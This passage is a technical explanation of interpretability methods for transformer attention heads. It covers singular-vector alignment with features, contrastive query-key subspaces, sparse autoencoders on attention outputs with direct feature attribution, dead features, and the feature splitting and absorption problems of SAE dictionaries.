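Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads that did more induction on repeated random text had lower $\rho$, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This makes sense if induction heads match content regardless of distance. But $\rho$ is a rough detector, since the ten strongest induction heads all had $\rho$ in the lowest 7% of heads in one model, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B. $\rho$ also measures how much a head could respond to position, which may differ from what it does on a given text.

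### Token pairs as a basis

With the coordinates arbitrary, meaningful directions have to come from somewhere else. The vocabulary supplies one set, because every token has a known starting vector. Let $W_E$ be the matrix whose columns are those vectors and $W_U$ the final matrix that produces the logits. For a model with one attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues multiply everything out, leaving aside position and normalisation:

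$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, e_j$$

The vector $e_j$ has a single 1, which marks the token at position $j$. The first term depends only on the current token, so at best it can capture which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head then has two tables with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ contains the score of every query token with every key token, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ contains the effect of every attended token on every logit.

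Together the tables describe skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C". The current token B attends back to A, and this raises the probability of C. Examples include "keep … in mind" and the mistaken "keep … in bay".

"Sally … Aunt Sally" is a skip-trigram too. A one-layer model could complete the Aunt Sally prompt if its score table had a large entry for "Aunt" with "Sally" and its output table copied names. But its weights would have to contain that particular pair, which the two-head induction circuit doesn't require.

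Neither $M$ nor a rotation of the residual stream changes these tables, so their entries are meaningful. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, and they are far from independent because a matrix of rank 64 or so generates them all.

The larger problem is that the tables are exact only when the head's inputs are token vectors, and in later layers the stream also contains what earlier layers wrote. An induction head can therefore attend from "Aunt" to "Sally" even if its own score table has no large entry for that pair.

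In their 2022 paper *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar and colleagues projected weights from all layers of the model onto the token vectors and read off the tokens with the largest values. They could also use a shared vocabulary to match the parameters of separately trained models, which suggests that the projections capture something real. But the approach assumes that middle layers still use the directions of the token vectors, and a property that no single token expresses will appear at best as a list of loosely related words. Later work keeps the form of these rules but replaces tokens with dictionary features.

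### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition (SVD) takes its directions from the head's own weights. It writes the QK matrix as a sum of at most $d_h$ pieces, and the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) splits in the same way:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length one and are mutually perpendicular, as are the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. Each term contributes to the score only if the query side has a component along $u_k$ and the key side has one along $v_k$. This gives a list of 64 candidate pairs of directions, with no training and no dependence on $M$. (Parameter decomposition also cuts weights into rank-one pieces like these, but it chooses them by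 what happens when they are ablated.)

Every matrix has an SVD, so the existence of singular vectors is not evidence that they are meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) cites several studies that found signs that these directions coincide with features. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that heads in different layers communicate through low-rank subspaces defined by singular vectors. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found single heads that carry out several independent computations along different singular directions, as one would hope to see in a polysemantic head. Franco and Crovella traced circuits with singular vectors in 2024 and 2025. None of these studies explained in detail why the alignment should occur.

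To study that, Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the 2022 toy model of superposition. The model stores $N$ features as directions in $D$ dimensions and is trained to reconstruct which features are present. The head receives one query and several keys, each a sum of features, and is trained to match a target attention pattern that depends on specified feature pairs. The features and the QK matrix are trained together, so the researchers can compare them directly.

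With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that should attend when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. The trained QK matrix had one large singular value, whose left singular vector lined up with feature 0 and right singular vector with feature 1. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to learn 20 pairs whose target strengths fell steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target strengths.

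### What the alignment theorem proves

Franco and colleagues also prove a result for a single feature pair. Suppose the columns of $X$ are the query-side features and the columns of $Y$ the key-side features, and write $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = YY^\top$. Queries and keys are sums of random subsets of these features. The head learns to imitate the attention produced by a target matrix for the pair $x_1$, $y_1$:

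$$\Omega_T = \alpha\, (\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1)^\top$$

According to the theorem, the training loss has exactly one minimum, at $W_{QK} = \Omega_T$. The trained matrix then has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to the *covariance-whitened* features $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$.

1. At the minimum, the head's attention equals the target attention on essentially every sample.
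2. Two softmax outputs are equal only if the scores differ by a constant, so subtracting the first key's score gives $r^\top (W_{QK} - \Omega_T)(s_j - s_1) = 0$ for every query $r$ and key $s_j$.
3. The random queries and key differences cover every direction, so $W_{QK} - \Omega_T$ must be zero.

The whitening therefore comes from the choice of target. When other features overlap with the chosen pair, no matrix may exist that gives that pair a score of 1 and every other pair exactly 0. $\Omega_T$ is a sensible least-squares compromise, but the theorem shows only that a head can recover it. The proof doesn't cover the target in the paper's informal statement, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

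To see what whitening does, consider two query-side features of length one in a plane, 60° apart. The vector $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ points 30° away from $x_1$, at a right angle to $x_2$. A head that should respond to $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$ has to read along this direction rather than along $x_1$, the direction in which the model stores the feature. In this sense, a singular vector is a detector for a feature. The detector and the feature point in the same direction when $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity, that is, when the features are spread evenly over all directions.

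### Three hard cases

Real features probably aren't spread evenly. Using sparse autoencoder directions as stand-ins for GPT-2's features, Franco and colleagues measured how far $\Sigma_X$ departs from a multiple of the identity. Their measure is zero for a perfectly even spread, and it was between 10 and 55 depending on the layer. Their second theorem guarantees approximate alignment, but if both sides are equally uneven, its bound is informative only when the measure is below about 0.11.

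They therefore froze the toy model's features and stretched them along one random direction to reach GPT-2's range. The mean cosine between a feature and its nearest singular vector stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range. This is weaker alignment than it sounds, because the model has ten dimensions and a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$, which undoes the whitening, improved the alignment considerably, though for a real model one would first have to estimate $\Sigma_X$.

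Equal singular values are a problem of a different kind, because then the SVD has no unique answer. Suppose a head gives the same weight $\sigma$ to two perpendicular feature pairs, so that $W_{QK} = \sigma(u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top)$. Let $u_\pm = (u_1 \pm u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_\pm = (v_1 \pm v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top = u_+v_+^\top + u_-v_-^\top$$

Both sides are valid decompositions, and so is any other rotation within the two planes. Software will return one of them, and a researcher may well try to interpret $u_+$, which blends two unrelated features. If the singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle.

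Every multi-pair experiment in the paper uses unequal targets, so none tests what happens when targets are equal. This could easily matter in practice, because a head that matches repeated tokens probably weights "Aunt" and "Uncle" about equally. In such cases the head determines the *subspace* that the tied singular vectors span, but not the individual directions.

The remaining case is a head that must recognise more feature pairs than it has dimensions. A QK matrix of rank $d_h$ has only $d_h$ singular pairs. When Franco and colleagues gave a head five dimensions and up to ten feature pairs, the pairs with the highest targets each kept their own singular vector, and the weakest pairs all shared the last one. The head could no longer distinguish the pairs that shared a vector, so it could respond to the query feature of one together with the key feature of another.

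The researchers describe this result as preliminary, and they are somewhat reassured that most singular vectors still matched a single feature. But they tested only up to twice as many pairs as dimensions. An induction head has to match any of tens of thousands of tokens using 64 dimensions, so a token like "Aunt" is very unlikely to have its own singular vector.

### Do real heads decompose sparsely?

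Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present at two positions, then a few terms of the SVD should make up most of the score. Because the softmax responds only to differences, they decomposed the score at the attended position minus the average score at the other $m-1$ positions:

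$$\tilde s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)\; v_k \cdot \Big(x_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \ne j} x_l\Big)$$

They call it *sparse attention decomposition* when a few terms dominate this sum.

Pythia-160M is a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Earlier work had linked 12 of its heads to the indirect-object task, and these were tested on a prompt about Simon giving a basketball to Andrew. Early in training, many terms contributed to each head's score. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total, although some heads still needed many more. Most of the GPT-2 heads examined also needed few terms, averaged over 128 prompts.

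The biggest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, and randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values eliminated the sparsity. Both results are evidence against the idea that a few large singular values dominate.

So the singular vectors are special directions for the activations that reach these heads. It is less clear whether they are features. Activations in language models tend to share a few strong directions, and Franco and colleagues accept that some singular vectors may align with those instead. The count of terms can also understate how many terms matter, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total. If the terms are 5, 4 and −8, the total is 1, so the count stops at the first term even though the other two are also large. The researchers' other measure avoids this problem by using the absolute size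 of every term, and it showed the same trend in Pythia.

### Subspaces from contrasting pairs

When a researcher already knows which property to look for, the method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues) finds the directions a head uses for it by comparing pairs of positions that match on that property with pairs that don't.

Let $z$ be the property at the query position and $z'$ the property at the key position, both written as vectors, and let $w$ and $w'$ stand for everything else. Assume that the query and key are linear in these:

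$$q = Q_z z + Q_w w, \qquad k = K_z z' + K_w w'$$

Now average the matrix $qk^\top$ over many pairs. If $z$ and $w$ are independent and average to zero, the cross terms vanish and two terms remain, one for the property and one for everything else. Do this once for pairs with $z' = z$ and once for pairs with $z' \neq z$, keeping everything else comparable. The second term is the same both times, so it cancels in the difference:

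$$\Delta C = Q_z \Big( \mathbb{E}[z z^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z z'^\top \mid z' \ne z] \Big) K_z^\top$$

An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives a subspace of the queries and a subspace of the keys. The researchers set the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values are needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total. In a toy head with known variables, the method recovered the right dimensions when both variables fitted into the head together. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the counts were wrong.

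The most informative test on language models concerns binding, or how a model tracks which things belong together. Each prompt listed nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in. Earlier work had found that models use at least two mechanisms for this. One finds the box by its place in the list ("the second one"), and the other by the identity of the object ("the one with jam"). From 3,000 prompts, Lee and colleagues computed a $\Delta C$ for each mechanism in heads of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that attended to the correct box. The order mechanism usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity mechanism nine or ten.

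They then swapped the keys' components in these subspaces between the correct box and a randomly chosen wrong one. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, the correct box's key becomes

$$\tilde k_{\text{correct}} = k_{\text{correct}} + P\,(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{correct}})$$

and the wrong box's key receives the reverse change. Swapping either subspace alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. For order, the test prompts asked about objects that hadn't been used as the queried object when the researchers computed the subspace, so it isn't just a record of one object. This is stronger evidence than sparsity, because it changes the proposed unit and observes what happens to the attention.

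A similar experiment used heads that pick out list items of a requested category, such as fruits. Swapping a five-dimensional category subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention, so these heads must also use something the contrasts missed.

The same projections split each score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part wrongly favoured one box and the identity part wrongly favoured another, which the final attention weights alone would not have shown. However, where the two subspaces overlap, the shared part is attributed to whichever subspace the analyst removes first.

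The free choice of $M$ also affects this method, because it works on queries and keys rather than on $W_{QK}$. A change of basis turns $\Delta C$ into $M \Delta C M^{-1}$, which preserves its exact rank but generally not its singular values or right angles. The 99% cut-off, the projection $P$ and each subspace's share of the score therefore depend partly on an arbitrary scaling. Llama's rotary encoding restricts $M$ to one rotation and one scale per plane, and only the scales could change the numbers.

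The method finds only the features that the researcher contrasts. In the toy model, Lee and colleagues had defined one variable as a single feature with several dimensions, but it functioned as several independent features in the head. They take this as a warning that human-defined features may not match those the model uses.

### An earlier attempt at a basis for the whole network

Bushnaq and colleagues had tried to do without such labels in 2024, with the Local Interaction Basis. They wanted to choose directions for each layer of a network so that as few of them as possible interact with directions in the next layer. For each layer, their method dropped the directions in which activations hardly vary and rescaled the rest to equal variance. It then rotated the axes to align with singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to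 this layer's. Finally, it scaled each direction by its effect on later computation and dropped those with no effect.

Unlike an SVD of the weights, this procedure accounts for which directions the data occupy. Equalising the variances also removes the effect of any earlier stretching of the axes. In a small network trained on modular addition and in an image classifier, the new directions interacted more sparsely than principal components did. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found no substantial improvement in sparsity or interpretability, and concluded that the method in its current form wasn't applicable to large language models.

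Superposition is a likely reason. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, rotating or rescaling the axes cannot give each feature its own axis.

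## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

A dictionary can have more directions than the space has dimensions, so it doesn't face this limit. In each attention layer of GPT-2 small, the heads together produce 768 numbers per position. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to express those numbers as sums of a few directions out of 24,576 or more. The unit is then a property that the whole layer writes at a position. In the Aunt Sally prompt, it might be "'Sally' comes next, because it followed this word before".

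An attention layer's output comes entirely from the value vectors at particular positions, so we can trace each feature of an SAE trained on that output back to the heads and positions that supplied it. An SAE trained on the residual stream also picks up what the MLPs have computed.

### Where to attach the SAE

The narrowest option is to train the autoencoder on the result vector of one head, $r_i^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j$, which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. A dictionary trained on this vector can separate the head's different functions. But if three heads produce a feature together, each head's dictionary will contain only a fragment of it.

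The broadest option is to train the autoencoder on the layer's output, after $W_O$ has mapped each head's result to the residual stream and the layer has summed them. The dictionary directions then lie in the same space that later layers read from, but a direction no longer shows which heads contributed to it.

Kissane and colleagues chose a point in between, just before $W_O$, where they stacked the results of all heads into one long vector $r_i$. A feature can still draw on several heads there, and its decoder direction $d_m$ splits into one slice $d_m^h$ per head. They used the relative length of a slice to estimate how much head $h$ contributes to feature $m$:

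$$\text{share}_{m,h} = \frac{\lVert d_m^h \rVert_2}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_m^{h'} \rVert_2}$$

This score picked the ten features per head behind the estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic.

The score depends on an arbitrary scale. If we multiply one head's $W_V$ by 100 and divide its $W_O$ by 100, the model behaves as before, but that head's results become 100 times longer. An SAE trained on them would have much longer slices for that head. Measuring the length of $W_O^h d_m^h$ instead would correct the score, but training would still penalise errors in that head more heavily. For the same reason, SAEs trained on the vectors before and after $W_O$ may not find the same features, although Kissane and colleagues expected them to because the two vectors are linearly related.

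### Direct feature attribution

Let $w_m$ be the row of the encoder that detects feature $m$, with one slice $w_m^h$ per head. Before the ReLU, the feature's activation at position $i$ is

$$w_m^\top r_i + b_m = \sum_h (w_m^h)^\top r_i^h + b_m = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w_m^h)^\top W_V^h x_j + b_m$$

The first step splits the dot product by head, and the second substitutes the definition of a head's result. With the attention pattern fixed, the activation is therefore a sum with one term per head and source position, plus a constant. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Each term is an attention weight multiplied by a readout, which measures how much of the feature that head would supply if it attended only to that position. The same method works for an SAE on the layer's output if we replace $w_m^h$ with $(W_O^h)^\top w_m$.

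In this example, a layer has two heads and the input is the three tokens "Aunt Sally Aunt". We want to explain a feature that represents "'Sally' comes next" at position 3. The numbers are invented, and each cell shows weight × readout.

| | "Aunt" (1) | "Sally" (2) | "Aunt" (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 4.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.5 |
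| Total | 0.3 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 4.7 |

With a bias of −0.5, the feature's activation is 4.2. Nearly all of it comes from "Sally", mostly through head 1. Head 2 attends mostly to the first "Aunt", but this adds nothing to the feature because the readout there is zero.

We can repeat the procedure for earlier layers. Each $x_j$ is a sum of residual-stream features that earlier layers wrote, and some of those layers are attention layers with their own dictionaries. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that follows such chains in GPT-2 small, holding attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed. They note that He, Ge and colleagues used the same linear structure in 2024 to study how SAE features combine in a model of the board game Othello.

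For example, in the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", a layer-10 feature at the last token gets its largest contribution from "is". One path from there leads back to a layer-2 attention feature that is active just after "Dave", so the model seems to carry information about Dave by way of "is". But this path explains only part of the activation. At "is", the SAE's reconstruction error contributes 0.13 and the feature on the path only 0.06. The largest source of that feature is an MLP, and the tool can't trace further back through it because MLPs are not linear. Transcoders offer a way around this because, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, the direct connections between their features are linear once the attention patterns are frozen.

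### How good the dictionaries were

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small, one layer of Gemma-2B and the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. To test an SAE, they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On this measure, called "loss recovered", 100% means the predictions don't get worse, and 0% means they get as bad as when the activations are all set to zero.

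| Model | Dictionary size | Average active features | Loss recovered | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, second layer | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97%, mean 80% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Zeroing a whole layer is a harsh baseline, so it makes the recovered share look better. Two of the paper's authors rated interpretability by inspecting 30 features per SAE, leaving out features that were almost never active. With so few features, the 60% for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%.

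Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features predict a particular token because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Local context features are active for a short stretch, for example within a question that starts with "Which". High-level context features stay active for almost the whole text, for example when it is about pets.

The researchers studied one feature from each family in GELU-2L. The induction feature predicts "board". On random repeated text, it was active only where "board" was about to repeat. In a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk…", the model predicts "board" anyway, but the feature became active only when the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the text. Removing the feature increased the model's loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token. One induction head accounted for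 94% of the variance in the feature's activation.

The "Which" feature drew on three heads, each explaining more than 10% of the variance. A list of heads, or an SAE on a single head, would break up such a feature. For this feature and the pet feature, the researchers relied on attribution and on the tokens that the decoder directions promote, without a matching ablation. All three features were also weakly active in unrelated contexts.

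In the same SAE, 586 features came mainly from the induction head, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction on their own token, compared with 3 of 500 other features. This splits induction into many token-specific features, whereas a head-level account covers all of these cases with a single rule. If larger models also have one such feature for each token, their SAEs will need enormous dictionaries.

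### Long and short prefixes

Features can also reveal differences between heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5. Many of the top features for head 5.1 were active only when at least two tokens in a row had repeated, as in "A B C … A B", which leads to C. Kissane and colleagues guessed that 5.1 needs a long prefix, whereas 5.5 needs only one matching token.

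They tested this without SAEs. On random repeated tokens, they measured the average attention to the token that induction would predict. For head 5.5 it was already about 0.7 with one matching token, while for head 5.1 it rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the prefix got longer. They then replaced the earlier "A" with a random token in real long-prefix examples, leaving only "B" to match. Average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1, but head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

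This is good evidence that the heads differ, and it doesn't depend on whether the SAE features are real, but it covers only one pair of heads. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work that found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model.

### Before or after "and"

The most interesting result concerns the indirect-object circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that heads at the second "John" pass on a signal about the position of the first "John", but they couldn't say how the model encoded that position.

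Kissane and colleagues decomposed the layer-5 attention output at the second "John" into features and removed them one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference between the two names by more than 0.2. Two were active on repeated tokens that had earlier appeared before "and", and the third on repeated tokens that had appeared after it. This suggested that the model tracks which side of "and" the repeated name was on, rather than counting positions. All three came mainly from head 5.5, whose attention pattern would have looked like ordinary induction in each case.

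They checked this with activation patching, again without SAEs. In each experiment, they ran the model on an altered prompt and copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" into the original run. They measured the logit difference on a scale where 0% is the logit difference with those outputs set to zero.

- In one experiment, they changed the names, added text at the start and added more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.
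- In the other, they changed only "and" to "alongside". The model kept 43%.

The second result rules out a general signal such as "second name in the sentence", which wouldn't depend on the word "and". But Kissane and colleagues' hypothesis that the signal depends *solely* on which side of "and" a name is on is probably too strong. When they tried other replacements for "and", "plus" kept 68% of the logit difference and "including" kept 29%. The heads may respond to words that join two names, and most strongly to "and".

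The SAEs couldn't describe the whole circuit. When the researchers replaced the real activations with reconstructions on this task, layers 1 to 6 worked about as well as before. Replacing the activations in layers 0, 7 or 8 clearly reduced the logit difference. Replacing them in any of the last three layers increased it but distorted the model's predictions in other ways. The researchers suspect that the SAEs for these last layers lack features for the negative name movers, the heads that lower the correct name's logit. They also suggest that later layers need a separate, rare feature for each name, which would be hard for an SAE to learn.

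### The pattern remains unexplained

Direct feature attribution takes the attention weights as given, including head 1's weight of 0.8 on "Sally", as does Elhage and colleagues' analysis with recorded patterns. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although in an appendix they split one attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Rules that connect the features entering a layer to those leaving it have the same limitation unless they also explain the attention scores.

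Treating the attention pattern as fixed can also give the wrong prediction about an intervention. Suppose we prevent both heads in the two-head example from attending to "Sally". From the table, we would expect the feature to lose 4.6 and switch off, since 4.7 − 4.6 − 0.5 is negative. But the softmax redistributes the attention to the two "Aunt" tokens. Head 1 now gives 0.5 to each, and its total becomes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Head 2 gives 0.875 to the first and 0.125 to the second, for a total of about −0.13. After adding the bias of −0.5, the feature is still active at about 0.38.

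### Open dictionaries

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so much of this work relies on published ones. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including the attention layers. He, Shu and colleagues released Llama Scope for Llama 3.1-8B the same year. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that the two suites use activations from different points in attention. Gemma Scope uses the concatenated outputs of the heads and Llama Scope uses the attention layer's output, so only Gemma Scope's decoder directions can be split directly by head.

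Google DeepMind's successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, dates the release to December 2025. It includes attention SAEs for every layer, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. For the instruction-tuned 4B model, the *gemma scope 2 4b it* download page lists a wider choice of sizes and sparsities at four depths. By the time of the release, the team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but it still hoped others would find the SAEs useful.

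### Dead features

Many features in an attention dictionary are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never active over 10 million tokens. They trained a dictionary of about a million features on a middle attention layer of Llama 3.1-8B, and 87% of the features were dead. They also trained smaller SAEs with 32,768 features at several depths. The last three columns show the share of dead features when the SAE allows 32, 64 or 128 active features per position.

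| Activations | Effective rank (of 4,096) | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

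Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that attention outputs occupy too few directions. They measured this with the effective rank, which for singular values $\sigma_k$ of the activations is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The effective rank of a set of activations equals the full dimension if they spread evenly over all directions, and it falls as they concentrate in a few. Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This is partly because the matrix $W_O$ shrinks some directions much more than others. An SAE's features usually start as random directions, many of which lie mostly outside the directions where the activations concentrate. These features may never become strong enough to be selected, and so never get trained.

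To test this, the researchers projected the SAE's starting directions onto the 768 directions in which the activations vary most. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 50 active at a time, the average number of dead features fell from about 16,144 to 4. Starting in a random subspace made training worse, so the choice of directions matters.

However, low rank can't fully explain dead features. In the table, layer 23 has a higher effective rank than layer 15 but more dead attention features when 128 are active. The residual streams of those two layers have almost the same effective rank, yet 46% of features die in one and 0.3% in the other when 32 are active. Wang and colleagues describe the link between low rank and dead features as a strong correlation with an unresolved cause.

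The optimiser may also cause dead features. It keeps a running average of past updates for each parameter, which can become out of date while a feature is inactive and cause a damaging jump when the feature is next active. Using an optimiser that updates only the active features, together with the new starting directions, reduced the share of dead features in the million-feature dictionary to below 1%. The new starting directions also reduced the number of dead units in Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers developed by He and colleagues.

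Reviving dead features improved the dictionaries only slightly. In the 32,768-feature SAE, it brought almost half the dictionary back into use but reduced the reconstruction error by only about 5%. The features weren't clearer either. In a blind rating of 50 features from each version, 17 from the new SAE and 18 from the old one had a clear pattern without exceptions, and 8 from each had no discernible pattern.

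## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

A dictionary feature is easy to label when the texts that activate it share a theme, but the label only describes when the feature is active. The model may still compute with different parts. Direct feature attribution doesn't settle this, because it would split the activation of a random direction among heads and positions just as exactly. Anyone who explains attention with SAE features is therefore relying on a further claim, that these features are the parts the model itself computes with. The claim has four premises:

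1. Each property the model represents is a direction in activation space, with a strength.
2. Only a few properties are present at any one position.
3. The directions that rebuild the activations with the fewest active features are therefore the model's own.
4. Later layers, including their attention heads, read those same directions.

If premise 3 holds, there is one correct dictionary. Enlarging an SAE should then add missing features without changing the existing ones, and two training runs should produce mostly the same features.

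### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction error fell if the added features carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if they duplicated information it already had. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE mostly reduced the error.

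By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. So small dictionaries leave out things that a larger one could in principle include.

But enlarging a dictionary also changes the features it already had. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, where a feature in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour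 and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square.

The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions $f$ and $g$ of length one, each present with strength 1. Dictionary directions also have length one, so an SAE can write the sum in two ways:

$$f + g \;=\; 1\cdot f + 1\cdot g \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{f+g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

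An SAE can reconstruct a blue square exactly using either separate "blue" and "square" features or one combined feature. The separate features incur a total penalty of $2\lambda$, while the combined feature incurs only about $1.41\lambda$. A large enough SAE will therefore tend to learn "blue square" even if the model handles colour and shape independently.

To see whether real features are combinations of this sort, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

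The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the named parts leave out much of what makes up the Einstein feature. The method also doesn't check whether later layers respond to the Einstein feature as a whole or to "scientist" and "German" separately. Still, a larger dictionary evidently doesn't simply bring us closer to the smallest parts. Supporters of parameter decomposition claim their method avoids splitting.

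### Absorbed features

Training an SAE to use fewer active features also causes a less visible fault when one property implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. It still reconstructs the activation perfectly, with one active feature instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem feature absorption.

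They first produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular properties in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four features. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let property 1 occur only together with property 0. After this change, the feature for property 0 was inactive whenever property 1 was present, and the feature for property 1 pointed along the sum of the two directions. The properties in this model are directions, and few are present at once, yet training found the wrong dictionary. So premise 3 doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2.

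An example from Gemma 2 2B shows the same pattern. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and classifies that property with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. Feature 1085 has only about a fifth of feature 6510's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as strong on this word, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

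Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

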